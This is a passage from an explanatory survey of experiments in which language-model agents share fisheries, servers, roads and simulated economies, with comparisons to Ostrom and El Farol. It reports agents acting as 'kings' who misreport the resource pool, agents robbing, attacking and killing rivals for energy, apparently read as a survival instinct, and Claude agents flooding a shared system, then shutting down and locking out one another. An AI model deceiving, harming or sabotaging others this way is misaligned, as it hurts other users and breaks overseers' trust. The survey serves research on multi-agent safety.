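Luke ends up with just under 50 tons, less than half of the 120 it could have had. Asking for the whole lake in the first month would leave Luke with only 60 tons, because the others would still get their 10 tons each. A patient agent therefore has a selfish reason not to destroy the fishery.

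It has less reason to be fair. If the other four respond to Luke's first catch by cutting their own to five tons each, the total catch falls to 40 tons and the lake stays at 80. Luke then catches 240 tons over the year and the others 65 each. This comes close to domination, although Luke is no stronger than the others, who give way because the lake would otherwise be emptied.

### What happened in 2024

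Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two other settings with the same arithmetic, sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Most models of the time never kept a resource going for 12 months. Five did at least once, and the best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 per cent of its runs. Many of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month every time.

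The average combines settings with very different results. GPT-4-turbo survived all five runs in the fishery, as did GPT-4o, but it never lasted more than two months on the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have only one quantity to think about, whereas the pasture has both grass and sheep. A group could also survive while underusing its lake. GPT-4o's fishers were so cautious that they caught only about 71 tons each.

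Discussion reduced overuse, which rose by 22 per cent when Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four most successful models. More than half of the messages were negotiation, and in most conversations the agents agreed on a sustainable limit. When the models had to choose a catch alone, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time.

Agents in GovSim first talk after the first catch, when many lakes are already empty. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by starting its version of the fishery with a round in which the agents only talk. Some agents can coordinate without talking first. In a sample month from *Theory of Scene* (2026), prompts led the agents to consider how their roles and tasks overlapped before they acted, and all five chose to catch 10 tons without anyone proposing it. An equal split is easy to find when all the agents are alike.

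### "What if everybody did this?"

Piatti and colleagues thought most models failed because they could not foresee the long-term effects of greed. They borrowed a remedy from moral philosophy called universalization, judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone caught more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink next month.

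Adding the extra sentence raised average survival by four months and the average agent's total catch by 29 tons or the equivalent. In the fishery, agents running on Claude-3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B had depleted the fish stock in the first month of every run. With the extra sentence, they sustained it for all 12 months in every run.

It is unclear whether moral reasoning caused the improvement, because the sentence also included the sustainable amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that without the sentence, five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. With it, they caught the full 120 tons each over the year. The agents may have overfished simply because they didn't know the sustainable amount.

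Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which housemates had to remove trash before it made their home unlivable. The arithmetic was the same, but most of the models that had failed with fish succeeded. Some even discussed taking turns, which none did in the fishery. This suggests that the way a problem is presented can matter as much as its incentives.

*Kant-Q* (2026) applies universalization more literally, using simple learning programs instead of language models. With a baseline method, the fish population in the GovSim lake survived and agents caught an average of 113 tons each, but their shares were unequal. When the programs instead learned a single action for all five agents to take, each agent caught 120 tons. This second method finds the best common rule, but it doesn't allow one agent to take more than the rest, so it cannot explain why an agent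 free to break the rule would keep it.

### Newcomers and mixed populations

Piatti and colleagues tested how a group of GPT-4o agents coped with a selfish outsider. Four agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to make money, take risks and not care whether any fish remained. Across the three settings, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, although the fishery, one of the three, survived every run. In one example, the newcomer began with a large catch but cut back after talking to the others, perhaps because they were persuasive or because GPT-4o tends to cooperate even when instructed otherwise.

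Curvo and colleagues studied mixed populations, in which agents run on different AI models. Groups made up only of DeepSeek-V3 agents could sustain the lake's fish stock, but groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents could not.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | All | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | One in three | 6.3 |
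| 2 | 3 | None | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | None | 1.3 |

In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 the next month if everyone else did the same. This kind of persuasion worked only if the lake survived until the first discussion, which depended on how many agents overfished at the start.

The better models did not always keep a mixed group from collapsing. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, although GPT-4-turbo did as well as DeepSeek-V3 when all five agents ran the same model. A model's record in groups where every agent runs the same model is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with one careless member. Curvo and colleagues also report that the better agents sometimes took less than their share to prevent a collapse, as Luke's neighbours did in the example above.

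### When one agent has more power

The agents in GovSim all have the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one of four agents an advantage. The agents share a pool worth $120, and what remains after each round doubles, up to the original amount. In the first version, the agents are equals who choose at the same time and can take at most $30 each. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie. The agents cannot talk freely or punish anyone.

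Borah tested eleven models. The survival rate was 35 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 73 per cent lower with a king and 87 per cent lower with a king that could lie. Among the six models Borah examined most closely, kings misreported the size of the pool in 94 per cent of rounds. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run among equals and under a boss, but under a king the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. GPT-4o was an exception, surviving every run even with a king, as long as the king could not lie.

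GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, so ignorance does not explain these failures. As king, it took nearly everything left in the first round. The whole group earned $42, compared with about $1,030 when four GPT-4o-mini agents played as equals, so the king would have done much better by leaving the pool alone. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels barely changed the results for the two models that Borah tested this way.

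These agents also knew how many rounds remained. In the runs that survived, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little for most of the game and then a large share in the last round. People behave in roughly the same way in repeated games with a known end.

Borah adapted the game from an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which people played only once. Human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o kings took $17.40 in their first round, and GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. Because only the AI kings had later rounds to protect, one would have expected them to take less than the humans.

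### Ostrom's conditions and the use of punishment

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom rejected the idea that only state control or private ownership can prevent overuse of shared resources. One of her cases was the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. By the early 1970s, competition for the best spots had led to sometimes violent conflict.

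Members of the local cooperative spent about a decade working out a solution. Every September they list the eligible fishers and the fishing spots, which are far enough apart that nets in one do not block fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting spots. Every boat moves one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day after that. Everyone gets a turn at the best spots, and anyone who takes a spot out of turn will meet the fisher whose turn it is. The mayor and the local police hold copies of the list, but the fishers monitor the system themselves and settle the few disputes in the coffeehouse.

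Ostrom compared cases like this with others that failed and identified eight conditions that tend to hold where commons last. GovSim's fishers meet more of these conditions than one might expect.

| Ostrom's condition | GovSim's fishers |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes, five named agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possible, since they can agree on any limit |
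| Users take part in making the rules | Yes, in the monthly discussion |
| Monitoring of users and the resource | Yes, the program reports every catch |
| Penalties that start small and increase | No, only criticism |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Only the discussion |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Yes, nobody interferes |
| Several layers of organisation in large systems | Unnecessary for five agents |

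Monitoring is the largest of these built-in advantages. GovSim's agents automatically get a complete and truthful report, whereas real fishers have to watch one another. Alanya's fishers still lived under a state, so their case is evidence for self-government but not for peace under complete anarchy.

GovSim's fishers lack, above all, a way to punish one another. In laboratory experiments in 1992, Ostrom, Walker and Roy Gardner found that people sharing a resource did much better when they could talk. Penalties without talk helped less, because people spent so much imposing them. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of penalties did best. In 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that cooperation in a related game declined without punishment but rose when people could pay to fine those who contributed little.

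Language models may be less willing to punish others when doing so means a loss to themselves. Borah cites a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to opt out of such punishment and left the burden of cooperation to others. The same free-riding arises when members of a group would rather let the others fight.

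### When the lake cannot feed everyone

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) avoids this problem by letting agents make laws that the simulation enforces. The agents write each law as a short program and adopt it by majority vote. A law can limit catches, fine offenders, share savings or expel a member. Each agent has a viability minimum of seven tons a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short.

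Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on three lakes, two of which shrink during the run. Five agents need 35 tons a round in total. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving.

| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| 65 tons | 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
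| 56 tons | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement on the largest lake was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. The laws also introduced a kind of central authority, since the software made every agent obey them. The runs without laws are therefore better evidence about agents with no central authority. Even with plenty of fish, at least one agent starved or the lake collapsed in nearly half of those runs.

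These models differed widely in their scores. They are newer than Piatti's, but the viability minimum makes the test harder, so the scores can't be used to judge whether models have improved. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took exactly seven tons each on the largest lake and survived every run without laws. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents exhausted the same lake in about three rounds without laws, but with laws they survived in four runs out of five. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, yet on average fewer than two of the five survived. The others starved while the lake was full of fish, a failure that measures of overuse would miss. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better.

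The smallest lake can feed four agents. In the coalition models discussed earlier, a majority that could safely expel the others and take their share would do so. Rehm's agents often proposed laws to expel members but seldom passed them. Across the three lakes, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposed laws whose preview named the agents to be expelled.

The voters' reluctance to expel other agents was not a firm principle. In a controlled test, voters approved a law on 8 per cent of ballots when it would expel a named agent at once, and on 55 per cent when the expulsion came later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters who approved the delayed version understood what it would do, since two thirds of all voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons.

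Rehm also tried three changes on the smallest lake. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 15 per cent, which was not a statistically clear improvement. Letting agents reason at greater length raised it to 27.5 per cent, and in every successful run the agents expelled members. Starting with a shared reserve of 100 tons also raised it to 27.5 per cent, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents survived. Longer reasoning helped here, although it hurt in the study of punishment, perhaps because Rehm's agents gave up nothing to enforce their laws.

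### How much depends on the prompt

On the smallest lake, Rehm's agents approved their own removal on 91 per cent of ballots after reading a one-sentence note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent after one about self-interest.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar dependence in a game where agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. This allocation rule is Hirshleifer's ratio form with m equal to 1 and money in place of fighting effort.

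Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If each maximises its own gain, both bid 0.5 and receive half the resource, worth 1, which leaves them with 0.5 after subtracting the bid. If both bid 0.1, they still receive half but are left with 0.9. However, an agent that bids about 0.35 against a bid of 0.1 is left with about 1.2, so each has a reason to bid more than 0.1.

Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests with Google's Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round moved to the selfish outcome. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. Agents given a third prompt lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint outcome. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2 kept its bid low in the next round, reasoning that its gain had still risen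 from 0.5 to 0.57 and that the other might follow.

However, the third prompt accounts for much of the result. It told the agents that lowering their bids together would benefit everyone, and advised them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation, which is close to describing tit for tat. The experiment shows that language models can carry out such a strategy without talking to each other, but not that they would have found it themselves.

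From the agents' written reasoning and their bids, Yao and colleagues inferred that each behaved as if it were maximising

V = own payoff + θ × others' payoffs − (γ/2) × (squared differences between bids)

where θ is the weight it gives to the others and γ is its preference for similar bids, which they link to fairness. In their model, θ shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining and drops almost to zero after another agent breaks the cooperation. It is also close to zero when an agent can see only the total of all bids. With more than two agents, cooperation did fail when they could not see each other's individual bids, so the free monitoring in GovSim may be more important than it looks.

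The ten agents on the cluster would get their instructions from ten different owners. If one owner asks for the largest possible gain today, its agent may break a pattern of cooperation that the other nine would have kept. Large differences between agents would add to the problem. Yao and colleagues found that agents assume others value the resource as they do, and that they stop matching the others' bids once those bids get too high for them.

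## Devices competing for limited capacity

A charging station with two sockets will still have two tomorrow, however many cars use it today, whereas a lake can run out of fish. The problem with a resource like the charging station is that too many agents may want it at the same time. The capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, measures this scarcity by dividing the number of agents the resource can serve at once by the number that want it. The cluster can give six of its ten agents the full 15 hours a day they could use, so its C/N is 0.6.

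Economists study resources with limited capacity using the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. It is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded. Everyone decides separately whether to go. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and the bar is packed. Agents that are alike can easily find an equal split of a fishery, but here some need to go while others stay home, which is harder when they are alike.

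### Johnson's seven agents

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, a March 2026 paper by the physicist Neil Johnson, applies this problem to AI in devices such as phones, cars and drones. Seven agents based on small language models repeatedly choose whether to request a resource or hold back. The resource can serve C of them and overloads if more request it. The agents don't know C or how many agents there are. As in the El Farol problem, an agent wins a round by requesting when there is room or by holding back when the resource overloads.

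Johnson compared agents at five levels of sophistication. At the lowest level, the agents flip identical coins, and at the second, their coins have different biases. The next two levels add language models with different built-in tendencies, and learning that adjusts a single number in each agent. At the fifth level, agents also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes. He calls these three additions nature, nurture and culture.

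### Why it matters whether agents choose alike

Suppose the resource serves two of the seven agents, and each requests it with probability 2/7, independently of the others. On average two agents request it. The probabilities that none, one or two request it are 0.095, 0.266 and 0.319, which add up to 0.68, so the resource overloads in 32 per cent of rounds. Johnson's agents could not have chosen this policy deliberately, because they did not know the resource's capacity or how many agents there were.

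Agents that choose alike make demand swing more widely. If each agent requests with probability p, the variance of the number of requests is 7 × p(1 − p) when they choose independently and 7² × p(1 − p), or 49 × p(1 − p), when all seven always do the same thing. If they split into groups of three, three and one, and each group decides as a block, the multiplier is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, a companion study, give the general formula:

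variance = N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The table shows what happens when C is 2 and p is 2/7 in every case.

| How the seven agents choose | Variance | Rounds with overload | Average requests in an overloaded round | Rounds with no requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.4 | 32% | 3.4 | 9% |
| In groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 3.9 | 49% | 3.8 | 36% |
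| All alike | 10 | 29% | 7 | 71% |

Variance is a good guide to how far demand is from capacity, but not to how often demand exceeds it. Seven agents that always choose alike overload the resource slightly less often than independent ones. But when they do, all seven use it at once, and in most rounds none use it. Correlation makes overload more frequent if agents normally leave some capacity unused. With p at 0.1, independent agents overload the resource in 3 per cent of rounds and identical ones in 10 per cent.

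### What Johnson found

More sophisticated agents overloaded the resource more often when the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) was below about 0.5, and less often when it was higher. They almost never overloaded it when capacity was plentiful. Forming groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when C was 2, but increased it slightly when capacity was plentiful.

Johnson places the crossover at the point where opposing groups first fit within the capacity, C. When seven agents split into groups of three, three and one, a group of three is too large for a capacity of 2. It just fits when C is 3, a capacity-to-agent ratio of 0.43, and the lone agent fits alongside it when C is 4, a ratio of 0.57.

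The variance argument explains less well why groups helped when C was 2. Splitting a crowd of seven into two groups of three and a single agent reduces the variance multiplier from 49 to 19, but in the table it raises the frequency of overload from 29 to 49 per cent, because either group of three can now cause an overload. Johnson's groups probably also changed how often their members made requests, or did not act entirely as blocks.

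When C was 1, the resource overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the favoured agents won 84.2 per cent of the time, so they must have won mainly by holding back while others crowded in. A device that needs bandwidth gains nothing from correctly predicting that it won't get any, so counting wins overstates how far these agents dominated. The overload rate is also close to what chance would produce, since seven agents flipping fair coins would overload a resource with room for one in 94 per cent of rounds.

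The experiment is a narrow test of intelligence. The models are far smaller than those that run most AI agents, and the groups depend on a mechanism Johnson added to the simulation. The agents also lacked the two numbers most useful to a capable planner.

### Larger models that know the capacity

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They could see how many agents had made requests in the last five to ten rounds. They could not communicate, and their instructions were to win as many rounds as possible.

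When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by a fair coin toss, the overload rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

Coin-flipping is a demanding comparison because an agent that wants to win has a reason to abandon it. If the other three agents toss fair coins, an agent that requests the resource wins when at most one of them does too, which happens half the time. An agent that holds back wins only when all three request it, which happens one time in eight. The two choices become equally good only when every agent requests the resource about 65 per cent of the time, and the resource then overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to this overload rate,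 so selfish play could explain their result without any failure of reasoning, but the larger models did worse.

It's unclear how much of the gap between large and small models comes from their size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the experiments also differed in the agents' personalities and the amount of randomness added to their choices, and they report no significance test for the comparison.

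Their figures are also hard to reconcile. Four agents can overload a resource that serves two only if at least three of them request it, so at an overload rate of 72.5 per cent, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a cluster of 42 agents that took part in overloads in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. If the 72.5 per cent rate comes from the same experiments, the cluster's average should be at least 24 per cent, even if its other 23 members never took part in an overload.

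Personality had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three large-model agents sharing a resource with room for one, the overload rate was 25 per cent when Mori and Johnson described all three as cautious and 89 per cent when they described them as optimistic. Caution could also keep agents from getting the resource. About a quarter of all the agents in the study rarely made requests, and their longest waits for the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents went 100 rounds without getting it. An agent with a viability minimum could fail this way without causing any overload.

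### Newer models and shared information

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides better evidence about correlated demand. In the paper's main test, nine agents each have one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A can take six jobs and server B two. An official report still lists A as out of service, but the agents also see a record showing that A has just completed a job.

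Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol all read this evidence correctly, and nearly every agent chose A, so each group completed about six of a possible eight jobs while B stood idle. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.9.

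Ezaki and colleagues then showed each agent a number without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different ones. Across all groups, agents saw each number equally often in both conditions, so only the grouping changed.

| GPT-6.1 Sol, 24 groups of nine | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to A, out of 216 | 160 | 158 |
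| Average jobs completed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Groups that completed all eight | 0 | 9 |

The agents asked for A almost equally often in both conditions, but each group divided its requests better. This is direct evidence that correlation by itself wastes capacity. Gemini improved in the same way. Haiku and Luna hardly responded to the numbers and kept choosing A.

These results also weaken Johnson's claim that C/N alone decides whether sophistication helps. The two servers could together take eight of the nine jobs, a ratio of 0.89, and A alone could take six. Capable agents still crowded A because the capacity was split between two servers and they all picked the same one. The ratio does matter, however, because when only six agents had jobs left, A could take them all and crowding there did no harm.

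More reasoning does not have a consistent effect either. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose every day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, agents running on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64 minutes. When the message added that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

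Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced the average time with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning at its default setting, averaged 92 minutes even without the warning. Its agents apparently inferred that others would follow the tip, so they all avoided the road.

Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with the same warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. The people did not attack anyone, and the agents could have had the same advantage by changing roads.

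Seeing what others do can make crowding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) placed ten agents running on the same small model in an El Farol game and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. The group tended to do worse when agents saw more of those choices. But in Yao and colleagues' bidding game, agents needed to see each other's bids to keep cooperating. Seeing others' choices helps when agents need to match each other's restraint, but may hurt when they need to choose differently.

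Agents that can talk to each other may still overcrowd a shared resource. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 GPT-4o agents could walk around a simulated bar and send messages to those nearby. The bar became uncomfortable with 12 agents inside, and in all ten runs attendance settled slightly above that number. One agent repeatedly left to make room for the others. However, the agents had no instructions to avoid crowding, and many of their messages were invitations to join them, so the result is weak evidence about what agents with a clear goal could negotiate.

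### Overuse without an enemy

Despite the violence its title suggests, Johnson's grouped version, "Lord of the Flies", does not let agents take another agent's place, disable a rival or threaten anyone. They also cannot negotiate, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have kept a bargain. The tribes are sets of agents that behave alike, and they do not combine their strength to rob someone as a coalition in the pillage game does. An agent's request harms others only by adding to demand, and in an overloaded round it harms the agent too.

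*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between agents collectively demanding more than a resource's capacity and a few agents capturing most of the resource. The two problems also have different remedies. Different numbers helped the nine agents choosing between servers, where weapons and guards would not have. The same applies to the cluster, where the owners could give each agent its own starting time. Agents would have some reason to keep to this schedule, since one that moved into a crowded slot would usually do worse. They have no such reason to keep to random requests, as the four-agent example showed.

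Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents heavily overused a shared system without any hostility. Claude agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a separate test, agents had incompatible instructions for the same software and could interfere with one another. They shut down each other's programs and locked each other out. This conflict required both clashing goals and the means to do harm.

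Agents that serve different owners may need more than a way to avoid making the same choice. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in four everyday settings, including a shared budget. In all four, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating priorities improved the results with the shared budget. A leader comes close to being a central authority only if the other agents must follow its decisions.

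## Simulated survival economies with robbery, attack and sabotage

Johnson's devices could crowd one another out but not attack one another. In four other experiments, language-model agents can rob, kill or sabotage one another. They must earn food or energy to stay active, or build up industry to stay in the game. The results range from constant raiding to four acts of sabotage in five runs.

### From robbery to a single ruler

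In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce Hobbes's account of how people escape a state of war by submitting to a ruler. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, each start with ten units of land and two of food, and eat one unit of food a day. Each day an agent can farm, rob, propose a trade or donate. Farming yields a random amount of food between zero and the number of units of land the agent has.

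The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, its chance of winning depends on the difference in strength, according to a logistic contest function. Strength has little effect, as an agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with 0.5 only 60 per cent of the time. A victim that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. The robber can then take any amount of its food and land, and is supposed to protect it from everyone else.

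In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case after 21 days. The table shows how behaviour changed across 85 runs, including those with altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Proposing a trade | 13% | 23% |

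Agents proposed more trades under a ruler, but still rejected about 70 per cent of them. No agent ever donated anything.

The peace under the ruler is hard to distinguish from domination. Subordinates cannot refuse their superior, so resistance had to fall whether or not they were content. Dai and colleagues counted robberies but did not measure how much the ruler took. The ruler also stands above everyone and can punish them, so these runs show how a central authority might arise, but they don't show how agents could do without one.

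The rules also made a single ruler very likely. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could only fall. Eight submissions were enough to put all nine agents under one ruler. Low decisiveness helps rivals coexist in Hirshleifer's model, but here a run of bad luck could make an agent submit permanently.

Memory affected how quickly a single ruler emerged. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only the previous day, a ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, probably because agents forgot their defeats and kept resisting. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it gained or lost a superior increased the time from 21 days to 36, but also reduced robbery. Changing the number of agents to five or 15, or changing how aggressive or covetous they were, made little difference.

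The main weakness is the prompt. It told agents that they were "not restrained by any ethical considerations", that robbery would raise their social position, and that they had to rob if they had less than one unit of food. It also told them to concede only after losing many times to the same robber. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable answers, agents only robbed and resisted. The early violence therefore seems to reflect these instructions more than what the agents would have chosen without them.

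Hunger does not explain it either, because all nine agents could have lived by farming. An agent with ten units of land harvests five units of food on an average day, enough for five days.

### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal. Their simulation follows Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and dies when it runs out. It can share energy with nearby agents, or "attack and kill" them to take theirs. The prompt does not mention any energy use or risk of failure for attacks.

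In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere on the grid. Killing the other could at best double an agent's remaining time. Because agents could see only a small area around them, they could not rule out finding food in that extra time.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With an attack, when told it was a game | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
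| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The third column shows the effect of adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The last column shows trials without that sentence.

The choice of model mattered more than anything else in this test, but model size does not explain the differences. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

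These percentages are much less precise than they look, because they appear to come from only six trials per model. That would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but another of their tests makes this doubtful. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison and warned them that stepping on the poison would kill them. GPT-4o usually held back, as an agent trying to survive would. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although it had attacked in half of the trials without food. Its behavior looks more like doing whatever each prompt seems to call for than following a survival instinct.

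The effect of scarcity is also unclear. In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked too, while GPT-4.1-mini did not. This suggests that agents attack less when there is enough to eat, but the longer runs also had more agents and more space, and let agents reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami did not repeat the two-agent test with only the food supply changed.

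### Paying for every token

Unlike the experiments described so far, *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) makes agents use up energy when they think. Each of its five agents runs on a different small open model and loses energy for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down, and only a donation from another agent can restart it.

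Each run lasts up to 30 rounds, and a round has three steps:

1. Every active agent recommends an action to each of the others and to itself.
2. Each agent privately decides whether to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing, which uses up ten units.
3. Agents that chose a job try to solve it.

The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions. Each round has four easy jobs worth 200 units each, four medium jobs worth 500 and four hard jobs worth 800. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward.

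In the competitive setting, Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy. The table shows averages over five runs. Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Size | Rounds active | Energy spent per round | Energy earned per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30 | 127 | 1.39 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30 | 104 | 1.13 |
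| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30 | 140 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 330 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 451 | 0.38 |

The three small models survived every run. The two larger ones shut down in every run because they spent more energy than they earned, and no agent donated anything to restart them. There were no attacks, so a log of attacks would not reflect the loss of two of the society's five members.

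### Why the larger models ran out of energy

The energy used by a call to a model is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size. A token therefore uses 0.03 units for a model of size 4 and 0.045 for one of size 9. This surcharge makes each of the largest model's tokens 50 per cent more expensive, but the largest model spent more than three times as much as the small ones. The rest of the gap comes from how much it wrote. Its spending implies about 10,000 tokens a round, compared with roughly 3,500 to 4,700 for the small models.

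The extra thinking did not bring in more energy. Multiplying the last two columns of the table shows that the largest model gained roughly 171 units a round and the small ones gained roughly 118 to 199.

An agent can expect to gain energy from a job only if its chance of solving the job, multiplied by the reward, is greater than the energy it uses. Qwen3.5-9B used 451 units a round, so to break even it would have had to solve 90 per cent of the medium jobs it tried, or 56 per cent of the hard ones. The reward for an easy job would not have covered the energy Qwen3.5-9B used. Gemma4-E4B used 127 units a round and could break even by solving a quarter of the medium jobs it tried.

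Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiment without the surcharge for size, so every model paid 0.015 units per token. All five agents then survived all 30 rounds. Qwen3.5-9B solved 56 per cent of its medium jobs, which made an attempt worth 280 units before any splitting, well below 451 but well above the 153 units it now spent each round. It earned more per round than any other agent but still kept less than most after paying for its tokens.

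Judging by its spending, it used about 10,000 tokens a round with or without the surcharge, and the other models' use hardly changed either. A model that could think briefly about easy questions and at length about valuable ones would have had a much better chance.

Capability was thus a handicap because capable agents had high running costs and the jobs did not reward them enough. The balance would have been different if the rewards had been twice as large, since an average medium job would then have been worth 560 units to Qwen3.5-9B. It would also have been different if small models could not do the most valuable jobs. A capable agent might also profit from its ability if it could rob or outmanoeuvre the others, which these rules did not allow.

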